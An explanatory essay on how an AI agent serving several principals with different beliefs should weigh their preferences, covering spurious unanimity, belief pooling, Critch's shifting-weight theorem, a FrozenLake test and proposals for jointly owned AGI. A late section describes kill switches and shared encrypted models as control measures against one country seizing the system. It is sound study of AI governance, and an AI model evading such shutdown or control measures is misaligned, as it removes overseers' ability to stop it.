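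Small differences of opinion are enough to produce such cases. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 60% and Bob at 55%. Consider the event that it rains and three tosses of a fair coin do not all land heads. Its probability is about 53% for Alice and 48% for Bob. If they want to watch different films, both will prefer a bet that shows Alice's film if this event occurs and Bob's if it doesn't to the bet with the films swapped. Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people have different priors and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

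### Whether spurious agreement should bind the group

Mongin argues that a group needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that a preference alone is not a reason. If the group may consider only its members' preferences and their reasons for them, it has to rely on the reasons, which conflict in the case of the bridge. The group is therefore free to support or reject the bridge, but it cannot use the unanimity to justify its decision. Gilboa and his coauthors likewise claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

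People trade because they differ, and nobody objects to that, but it matters whether they differ in taste or in belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) compare an example of each in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. In the first, one person values an apple as much as two bananas and the other values a banana as much as two apples, so they swap fruit. In the second, two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because one thinks the probability is 2/3 and the other thinks it is 1/3. The equations are the same in both cases, but Gilboa et al. accept only the fruit swap as a clear improvement, because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas at least one of the bettors must be wrong about the probability.

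A defender of ex ante Pareto can answer that the agent has no better access to the truth than the principals do. An agent that refuses the bet has to rely on its own probability, which may be worse than either of theirs. The defender can also reply that choices reveal a person's prior only if utilities do not depend on the state. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that some theorists respond by rejecting the notion of belief altogether, in which case no agreement counts as spurious. Rejecting belief seems a drastic way to save the Pareto condition, especially when principals can tell the agent what they believe.

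The more persuasive defence is that Alice and Bob have the authority to decide. If they own the cake and tell the robot to carry out their bet, it is hard to see why the robot should refuse. Mongin's essay is compatible with this defence because it distinguishes the Pareto condition from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Spurious agreement does not seriously threaten that principle. A joint instruction can therefore bind the robot even if the preferences behind it are not evidence that the bet is good for Alice and Bob.

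Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty, where its implications seem implausible. He imagines that everybody knows the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but both groups think the bridge is worth it. Mongin denies that their agreement binds the group. By the same reasoning, a couple's agreement on a seaside town would not settle their choice if she likes sailing and hates bars while he likes bars and hates sailing. Most people would call that town a good compromise. Mongin's objection to relying on agreement is strongest when the agreement depends on beliefs that cannot all be right.

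### Averaging the beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the Pareto condition only for acts where all principals agree on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. This weaker condition does not apply to the duel or to Alice and Bob's bet on the weather. They prove that a group satisfies the condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the principals' utility functions and its prior is a linear combination of their priors with coefficients that add up to 1.

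The part about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because acts with agreed probabilities behave like lotteries. The condition also restricts beliefs. Suppose every principal gives some event a probability of one half. Each is then indifferent between an act that yields x if the event occurs and y otherwise, and an act that yields y if the event occurs and x otherwise. The group must also be indifferent, so if it prefers x to y, it must give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to all events by dividing them into smaller ones.

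With equal weights, the group gives each dueller a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so it prefers no duel. The theorem does not guarantee equal or even positive weights, though stronger versions of the condition rule out negative ones. This approach means the designer can no longer guarantee that the agent will follow unanimous preferences when beliefs differ.

Averaging also fails in some cases where everyone agrees. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. An observer asks each person for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each knows that the number is even only if the other person also drew white, so each answers 10%. A person who had drawn black would have said 90%. The observer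 can therefore work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even, but the average of the two answers is still 10%.

This example counts against the restricted Pareto condition too, because the condition treats the 10% as an agreed probability. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) calls the problem complementary ignorance, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. The two people agree only because each lacks what the other knows. If they told each other their answers, both would change their minds.

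### Pooling beliefs in a group that learns

A group that averages its members' beliefs can also make bets that guarantee a loss. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a company whose board is split evenly about two factories. Half the board gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone considers the two results independent. A stockbroker offers the company a ticket for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every board member puts the chance of this at 5/9, which makes the ticket worth about $20,560, so the company buys it.

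A year later the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker offers a second ticket for $18,000, which pays $37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The board's average probability for this is 1/2, so the ticket seems to be worth $18,500 and the company buys it. Exactly one of the two tickets will pay, so the company has spent $38,000 and will get $37,000 back. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have sold a different second ticket with the same result.

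The company lost because averaging conflicts with Bayes' rule. Under that rule, a person who learns that an event has occurred rules out the states where it did not and rescales the remaining probabilities. The board members updated their beliefs first and averaged them afterwards, which gave a probability of 1/2 that balloons would fail too. If the board had averaged its beliefs at the start and then applied Bayes' rule to the average, the probability would have been 4/9. The second ticket would then have been worth about $16,400, and the company would have refused it.

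Geometric pooling removes the conflict. The group multiplies the members' probabilities for each state, after raising each to a power equal to that member's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(s) ∝ p₁(s)^w₁ · p₂(s)^w₂ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ

The weights add up to 1, so with two equally weighted members, each result is the square root of the product of their probabilities. Learning that an event has occurred does not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two states that remain possible, so the group reaches the same probabilities whether it updates before or after pooling.

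Dietrich combines geometric pooling of beliefs with a weighted sum of utilities. He proves that, with at least three states, only this kind of rule makes the group obey expected utility and Bayes' rule, depends continuously on the members' preferences, and satisfies a minimal Pareto condition, which applies only when all members hold identical priors. His example is a new version of the duel with three states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man wins only in the first state. The first man's utilities are the same as before, while his reckless opponent assigns utility 0 to dying and 1 to winning.

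| | Probabilities of the three states | Value of the duel | Value after learning that neither has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group, averaged beliefs | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric beliefs | 0.51, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.01 |

Before the news, both the group with averaged beliefs and the group with geometric beliefs, which follows Dietrich's rule, reject the duel even though both men want to fight. After the news, the first group would value the duel at 0.08 and accept it if it applied Bayes' rule to its own prior, but averaging the men's updated beliefs gives −0.19. The group with geometric beliefs gets 0.01 by either method.

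His rule can also override agreement that is harder to dismiss. With equal weights, geometric pooling gives the company's board a probability of 1/4 for each of the four combinations of success and failure. The first ticket then has a 1/2 chance of paying and is worth $18,500, so the company refuses it and is safe from the stockbroker. But every board member thought the chance was 5/9 and wanted to buy. This kind of conflict is unavoidable, since Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak prove that no rule can treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike, adopt every probability on which the members agree, and respect Bayes' rule.

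Geometric pooling gives the right answer for the urn. Each person who drew a white ball assigns probability 0 to every state in which their own ball was black. The product is then 0 for every state except two white balls, so the group becomes certain that both balls were white. But this also gives each member a veto. If Alice mistakenly considers a flood impossible, the group will too, whatever Bob believes.

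Geometric pooling also depends on how finely the states are divided. If Alice's probability of rain is 80% and Bob's is 20%, geometric pooling gives 50% when the only other state is dry weather. If dry weather is split into sunny (10% for Alice, 70% for Bob) and cloudy (10% for both), the group's probability of rain rises to about 52%, although neither has changed their mind about rain. Averaging gives 50% in both cases. Dietrich answers that real people also revise their old beliefs when someone points out new possibilities, so averaging is not stable in practice either. That is a fair point about people, but it does not help a designer choose a list of states.

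### Separating beliefs from values

Pivato and Tchouante consider a group's utility function an ethical matter and its prior an epistemic one, and they think the best way to pool beliefs depends on the situation. They therefore doubt that one theorem should settle both, and look for a Pareto condition that restricts only the utilities.

Pivato and Tchouante use events about which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Alice may expect a hot day and Bob a cold one, but if each spreads their probability smoothly over the possible temperatures, both will put the chance that the sixth decimal of tomorrow's temperature is even at almost exactly one half. Their probabilities get closer still for later decimals. The Pareto condition applies only to the preferences that people settle on in the limit, as acts depend on later and later decimals. Pivato and Tchouante prove that it holds exactly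 when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions. The condition does not restrict the group's beliefs, so the robot could take its probability of rain from a weather service. But the robot would not have to agree with Alice and Bob even if both thought that rain was likely.

A second condition covers beliefs. It applies to acts with two possible outcomes when all principals agree on which outcome is better, such as bets on different events for a prize that everyone wants. If each principal has a single prior, the group's prior must be a weighted average of theirs. The urn example gives a reason for caution about this condition, because both people would bet against an even number of white balls and both would be wrong. The first theorem does not depend on this condition, and a designer can accept either one without the other.

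*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* endorses a change, without constructing a group prior, if everyone affected prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The duel fails this test because the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6. A business deal can pass even if the parties disagree. Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will earn $10 million, but she will not risk the $1 million it needs. Barry puts the chance of success at 30% and offers the money for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Any shared belief above 1/6 would make the deal attractive to both of them, so their disagreement is not the reason they trade. The 2004 condition does not cover this deal, because Agnes and Barry disagree about the probabilities.

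Applying the test requires knowing people's utilities but not their actual beliefs. The shared belief may be one that nobody holds. Some economists would require it to lie between people's actual beliefs, but the test's proponents answer that if each person may be wrong, they may all be wrong. A larger limitation for an agent that has to act is that the test does not rank options on which the principals disagree. The robot could use it to refuse a bet, but not to choose between Alice's favourite film and Bob's.

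### Groups without a single prior

The remaining option is to keep the full Pareto condition and relax the requirement that the group maximise expected utility under one prior. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that the Pareto condition can still force the group to ignore some members, even when the group's preferences come from a broader class that can take account of members' beliefs more flexibly.

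A group might also decline to rank some options. In a model introduced by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has a set of priors and considers one act at least as good as another only if every prior in the set supports that judgement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, add a second unanimity condition for such preferences. If every member declines to judge that X is at least as good as Y, the group must decline too. This condition leads to a severe impossibility even when all members have the same set of priors, which Kurata and Nakamura again attribute to spurious unanimity. Suppose Alice and Bob both think the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. Act X shows Alice's film if it rains and Bob's if it is dry, and act Y does the opposite. Alice declines to judge X at least as good as Y because the chance of rain may be only 30%, and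 Bob declines because it may be 70%. No single probability of rain would justify both of them in declining.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore weaken the condition. According to a companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the weaker version leads to rules under which, whichever prior one picks from each member's set, the group's set contains a prior that respects that combination. The group then keeps more of its members' uncertainty than it would with a single averaged prior, but it also leaves more pairs of options unranked.

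## Principals who disagree about probabilities over a sequence of decisions

An agent that makes a sequence of decisions also makes observations that show which principal's predictions were better. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that, for its policy to be Pareto-optimal ex ante, the agent must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs and shift weight towards whoever better predicted its observations. Critch and Russell published a revised version of the theorem the same year. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) added a test in a simulated grid world in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

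Critch wanted to make it easier for rival parties to share one AI system. In an interview with Filan (2020), he explained that Pareto optimality matters for this because, if a plan could be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, the first party may prefer acting alone and walk away needlessly. MIRI, the research institute where Critch then worked, expressed the hope in its announcement *New paper* (2017) that AI developers might come to prefer a jointly owned system to a race.

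### Betting on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob's robot is about to receive a cake whose colour nobody knows yet. They value cake as they did originally, at 30 for a whole one, 20 for half and 0 for none, and neither cares about the colour. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and Bob thinks the reverse. The robot sees the cake before it divides it.

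Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each assigns probability 0.9 to the colour that gives them the cake, so each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. An even split is worth 20 to each, so both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, but ex ante Pareto optimality requires the robot to respect it.

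Suppose instead that the robot gives Alice's utility a fixed weight r and Bob's 1 − r, and maximises the weighted sum after seeing the cake. The three options then score 30r, 20 and 30(1 − r), whatever the cake's colour. Critch and Russell consider each possible value of r.

| Weight on Alice | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | Alice expects 0 |
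| Exactly 1/3 | Splits the cake or gives it to Bob, which tie | Alice expects at most 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | Both expect 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits the cake or gives it to Alice, which tie | Bob expects at most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | Bob expects 0 |

Ties are a separate case because the robot could use the cake's colour to break them. With a weight of 1/3 on Alice, it might split a red cake and give Bob a green one. Alice would then expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 and Bob 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. However the robot breaks ties at this weight, Alice never gets more than half a cake, so she cannot expect more than 20. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would.

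Alice and Bob's bet on the weather had a similar structure, but the difficulty there was that the robot needed its own prior. Here the robot already knows the colour when it divides the cake, so no prior could help it, and it would have to change the weights instead.

The bet is attractive only because Alice and Bob disagree so much. If each were 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, and both would prefer the even split, which is worth 20. They value half a cake at two thirds of a whole one, so each must be more than two thirds sure to prefer the bet.

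### The set of achievable values

The theorem covers any finite number of steps. At each step, the agent makes an observation and then acts. Each principal has a model of the agent's task, which contains the possible states of the world, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the probabilities that a state produces a given observation. It also assigns a utility to each whole sequence of states, and this utility need not be a sum of rewards. Such a model is a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent sees only observations and has to infer the state. The principals' models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, but can differ in everything else.

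The proof starts by assigning each policy a pair of numbers, Alice's expected utility according to her beliefs and Bob's according to his. Plotted on a graph, the bet is the point (27, 27) and the even split is (20, 20). If the agent picks one of two policies at random before it starts, it achieves a point on the line segment between theirs. The achievable points therefore form a convex polygon, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

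The Pareto-optimal points lie on the polygon's upper right edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side. The slope of the line gives two weights, w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, and the policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

where E₁ is an expected value by Alice's beliefs and E₂ by Bob's. The robot can choose any of three divisions for each colour, so it has nine policies that use no randomness. Five of them are corners of the edge, and Alice's weight determines which one the robot follows.

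| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The even split isn't in the table because its point lies inside the polygon. With 60/40 beliefs, that point would be a corner, and the robot would choose the even split for any starting weight between 3/7 and 4/7.

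There is an exception when one weight is zero. A robot that gives Bob no weight could throw away something that only he values and still maximise the formula. Desai and colleagues avoid this problem with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another policy is strictly better for both principals.

### From a hidden coin to shifting weights

The weights in this formula never change, because they multiply expectations that the principals form before the agent starts. To work out what the agent should do later, Critch treats the weights as probabilities, as if a coin the agent never sees landed on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's with probability w₂. The side it lands on determines whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility is the correct goal.

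A policy's expected value in this imaginary world is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], as before. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob is therefore the best policy for a single imaginary principal who is uncertain about the result of the coin flip. This principal has one prior, but the utility of an outcome depends on that result. The construction avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem by using state-dependent utility, an approach he disliked.

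In economics, Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) had solved a special case in which a syndicate pays dividends over time. It found that the group acts like one individual whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members.

Since there is now only one principal, a standard result applies, Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. After any history, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility given that history, assuming that the agent will also choose its later actions in this way. One can therefore work out the policy backwards from the last step. The expected utility of an action after history h is

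P(Alice's side | h) · E₁[U₁ | h, action] + P(Bob's side | h) · E₂[U₂ | h, action]

The agent learns about the coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on principal i's side is proportional to

wᵢ · Pᵢ(observations | actions)

where the second factor is the probability that principal i's prior gave to everything the agent has observed, taking its past actions as given. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number does not change which action is best, so the agent maximises

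w₁ · P₁(observations | actions) · E₁[U₁ | h, action] + w₂ · P₂(observations | actions) · E₂[U₂ | h, action]

By the theorem, each principal's current weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they assigned to the agent's observations. A principal gains no weight by predicting the agent's actions, because both principals know the policy that produces those actions.

In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2. When the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. If Alice had instead given red a probability of 60% and Bob 40%, the weights would be 0.3 and 0.2. Giving Alice the whole cake would score 9 and splitting it would score 10, so the robot would cut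 the cake in half.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give the observations the same probability. This factor then drops out, and the agent maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with fixed weights. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's formula as this special case. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things the agent's observations cannot help settle. Suppose Alice believes that houseplants feel pain and Bob does not. The robot should use Alice's belief to judge how bad pruning is for her and Bob's to judge how bad it is for him, but their weights don't change, because the robot's observations would be the same whoever is right.

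### Using each principal's own beliefs

In the cake example, nothing is uncertain once the robot has seen the colour, so the example does not show why the agent needs the principals' own beliefs about what will happen next. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had already described a case where those beliefs matter. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise be worth 2 units of utility, and each AI values the contents of the safe at 3 units. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

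If the AIs act separately, each tries its own combination and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into a single AI that averages their priors, that AI gives each combination a probability of 45%, so it expects only 1.35 from a try and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that the usual notion of Bayesian rationality is inadequate for an AI that represents a group.

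An agent that follows Critch's formula can do better by trying both combinations and giving the contents to the AI whose combination works. Each AI values this plan at 2.7. Once the safe opens, the agent compares the probabilities the AIs had given that result, which were 90% for the successful AI and at most 10% for the other. If they started with equal weights, the successful AI now has at least nine times the other's weight, so the agent hands over the contents as planned.

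### A bet at every step

Critch interprets the shift in weights as the settlement of a bet. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they appear, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's rises by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If they don't, it falls by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Both principals welcome this arrangement beforehand because each expects to win. If the policy could settle another bet that both would welcome, it would not yet be Pareto-optimal.

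The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* compares this to Kelly betting, a rule from gambling theory for how much of one's money to stake. Suppose that before the robot sees the cake, Alice stakes a weight of 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob stakes 0.05 on red and 0.45 on green. If the cake is red, they split the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on red, so Alice gets 0.45/0.5 = 90% of it, the same as under Bayes' rule. The post shows that splitting one's stake in this way has the same payoff as a Kelly bet when the odds match the group's average belief, weighted by influence.

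The post also points out that the bets need not make sense for each principal separately. In the cake example, a robot that has already seen the colour splits the cake whenever Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds. A selfish Alice would not care about a bet that moved her share from 50% to 60%, but would care a great deal about one that moved it past two thirds. Bayes' rule does not account for these thresholds. The bets are justified because they keep the policy Pareto-optimal for the group. In a comment, the post's author adds that more cautious bets, which move less weight each time, would leave the wrong weights for later decisions.

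Critch also considers a more speculative interpretation, in which the agent is learning which utility function is correct. This fits the mathematics of the coin, and Critch suggests it might explain why some people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. But the coin is fictional, and Alice's correct prediction of a cake's colour is no evidence that her goals are better than Bob's. Her weight rises only because both of them accepted the bet.

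### How small disagreements add up

A disagreement that is too small to justify a bet on one observation can still decide who controls the agent in the long run. Suppose the robot notes each day whether the post arrives before noon. Alice expects this with a probability of 0.6 and Bob with a probability of 0.5, and both treat the days as independent. Each early delivery multiplies the odds of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each late one multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the post is early on 60% of days, the odds after 20 days are typically

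1.2¹² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 1.5

These factors keep multiplying. The table assumes that Alice and Bob start with equal weights.

| Days | Early deliveries | Odds of Alice's weight to Bob's | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 200 | 120 | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 600 | About 560 million to 1 | Nearly 100% |

If a cake of an expected colour arrives on day 20, the robot cuts it in half. By about day 35, Alice's share of the weight has passed two thirds, so she gets the whole cake, and typically every cake after that.

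Luck matters at first. If the post had been early on 10 of the first 20 days instead of 12, Bob would be ahead by 1.5 to 1. Even after 200 days, there is about a 9% chance that Bob is ahead if Alice is right about the post.

The weights depend on who predicts better, even if neither predicts well. If the post were early on 90% of days, Alice and Bob would both be far off, but Alice would be closer. After 20 days with 18 early deliveries, her weight would be 17 times Bob's.

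Bob's losses are heavy because he never reconsiders his 50%. Suppose he had started by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and had learned from the deliveries. He would have fallen behind faster at first, with odds of 3.8 to 1 against him after 20 days. But the odds would have grown to only about 12 to 1 after 200 days. After 2,000 days they would have been about 36 to 1, compared with about 300 quadrillion to 1 if he had stuck to 50%. Principals who allow for the possibility that they are wrong therefore keep much more influence over a long-lived agent.

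At the opposite extreme, if a principal considers something impossible and the agent observes it, that principal's weight drops to zero and can never recover. Under geometric pooling, Alice's mistaken certainty that there would be no flood forced the whole group to treat a flood as impossible, whereas here she would lose all her influence if a flood occurred.

### What the model assumes

The agent must remember all its observations and actions because the weights depend on that history. For example, a robot that forgot the cake's colour could not settle the bet. Because the weights depend on history, the combined objective is not Markovian unless the state records the current weights.

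The agent can also randomise, both at each step and once at the start, and it remembers the first draw. Without randomisation, the achievable points would not form a convex set, and some Pareto-optimal policies would maximise no weighted sum. For example, ignoring colour, suppose half a cake is worth only 12 to each principal. If the robot cannot randomise, the even split is Pareto-optimal. But its weighted sum is 12 for any weights that add up to 1, and the robot can always get at least 15 by giving the whole cake to the principal with the larger weight. If the robot can toss a coin for the cake, both principals expect 15 and prefer that to the even split.

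Randomising does not settle which Pareto-optimal policy to choose. At some weights several policies tie. In the cake example, when Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, the robot may follow the bet, follow the policy that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18, or use any mixture of the two. If Bob could get 20 without the robot, he would accept only some of these. Critch poses the open problem of making the agent aim for a particular point, such as one that leaves everybody better off than no agreement would.

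Both principals know the policy before the agent starts, and they have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They must also have stopped learning from their disagreement. If Alice learned that Bob had visited the bakery, she would want to revise her opinion about the cake before agreeing to any bet. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for Bob's information, but he doesn't have a procedure for such a trade.

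These requirements are hard to meet. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's opinions cannot disagree, so Alice and Bob must have different priors. Critch told Filan that different priors are realistic, since people differ in their genes and culture, but that common knowledge of a disagreement is not. For example, two people may argue about whether a lack of privacy would cause distress and go home without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". In his experience, people who keep talking about a persistent disagreement always discover a misunderstanding or a difference in information. Critch was criticising the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, but the criticism also applies to his own theorem, which requires common knowledge of the disagreement.

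The model treats the principals as ideal Bayesians, whose beliefs change only when they observe something. Critch considers this a major shortcoming, because people also change their minds by thinking. Two people who disagree about a bet may come to agree after an hour's reflection, without any new evidence.

The agent also has to know the principals' beliefs and utilities. In the referees' reports that NIPS published on *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one referee doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning", since the agent plans with models it receives in advance and does not learn from rewards. The second referee also thought the theorem removes the temptation to lie, because principals benefit from supplying an accurate model.

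The cake example shows that this is wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Bob reports his beliefs truthfully. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, but she tells the robot the chance is 50%. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.05, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 and Bob's is 0.45. An even split then scores 0.7 × 20 = 14 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, so the robot cuts the cake in half. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18. Critch was right to list honest reporting as an unsolved problem.

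Finally, the principals do nothing after they hand over control. Bob agreed to the bet when he expected to win it, but once the robot has seen a red cake, he knows he will get nothing, so he has a reason to switch the robot off or take the cake himself if he can. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, and they leave principals who keep some control over the agent to future work.

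## A test of the shifting-weight agent and the dispute over its fairness

Desai and colleagues built a small agent that follows the theorem and observed its behaviour in FrozenLake, a practice environment for reinforcement learning in which an agent crosses a grid of squares to earn a reward at a goal. At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west. Every move succeeds in one version of the lake, but in the other the ice is slippery, and each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

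The researchers put two goals on the grid. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery. The agent always sees which square it is on, so it is uncertain only about which principal is right about the ice.

### Eight moves without a slip

The best move depends on the agent's square and on the current weights, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Desai and colleagues therefore used point-based value iteration, which works out good plans for a sample of 331 of the agent's possible beliefs and reuses them for the rest.

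In the first run every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, but by frame 9 it had made eight moves, and it turned downwards, towards goal 1. Each success multiplies the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by 1.25⁸ ≈ 6.

The researchers then put the same policy on slippery ice, where the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

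The second principal, who allows for both outcomes, can still lose through bad luck. On slippery ice, eight moves in a row succeed about 17% of the time, so the agent would sometimes turn towards goal 1 even though the second principal was right. A later slip would send it back unless it had already reached goal 1.

### When the losing side finds out

Desai and colleagues simulated the agent 100 times from each situation in the two runs to find out when a principal might want to end the arrangement. They ran these simulations in the world as the losing principal believed it to be, so the average reward is an estimate of what that principal still expected to get.

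In the first run, the second principal's weight shrank from the first move, but their expectations stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. They believed the ice was slippery, so they expected a slip soon, and a single slip would have given them all the weight. In the second run, the first principal lost hope as soon as the agent slipped.

The losing principal may therefore be content until the agent changes course and then have little reason to stay. Anyone who drafts such an agreement can't rely on early complaints as a warning, and needs a way to bind that principal to the agreement from the start. Whether a principal would leave depends on what they could get elsewhere, which the experiment leaves out.

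The referees of Desai and colleagues' paper wanted more evidence. One asked for further experiments in environments that the agent can only partly observe, since the theorem was written for those. Another objected that the grid has very few states. The two runs show that an existing planning algorithm can compute a policy of this kind, at least for a tiny problem. They add nothing to the theorem, which already has a proof, and provide no evidence about human principals. One referee doubted that people would accept the rule, because they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them.

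### Why rivals might accept the rule

The main argument for shifting weights is that they can make sharing an agent more attractive than competing. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy their own robot, and each would expect 22 from competing for the cake. With any fixed weights, at least one of them expects 20 or less from a shared robot and so buys a separate one. The bet on the cake's colour gives each an expected 27, so both agree to share.

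Critch and Russell suggest that teams might share office software in this way, or that several companies or countries might share a security system. They are most concerned about two nations that could build a powerful AI system together. If the nations can't agree on its policy, each may rush to build its own, leaving both less time to make their systems safe.

Some proposals for joint ownership by states are now quite detailed, but they need not involve shifting weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites. Votes would depend on investment, with the United States holding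 52% and the other eight founding members holding 15% together. Changing the AI's basic goals would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could not do it alone.

Under this plan, a country that predicts badly keeps its vote, but if the votes work like fixed weights, the members pass up some bets that all of them would welcome. To stop the United States from breaking the agreement and seizing the system, Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, and giving each founder part of the encrypted model. With shifting weights, however, if one country could use a switch alone, a country that was losing its bets could shut everything down.

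The United States and China are far from sharing an AI system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the main American choice as between a US-led project and a multilateral regime that includes China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy. It is more hopeful about joint safety research, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

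MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two governments limit their talks to technical practices and exclude access to American models. Before the talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted the lack of trust between the two countries and warned against expecting a treaty. Rivals who are not yet willing to share control have little use for a better rule for dividing it, so allies or companies seem more likely to use one first.

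### The price of being wrong

Critch does not recommend his own rule. He told Filan, "I don't think that's how you should do things," and described the theorem as partly a negative result. He used the interview as an example. Suppose Filan knows that the recording software violates people's privacy, while Critch assumes it is safe. Critch agrees to the recording and later learns that a stranger has extracted his neighbours' conversations from it. He would have refused if he had known, so the cooperation depended on his mistake. A shared AI following the rule would settle a bet like this at every step.

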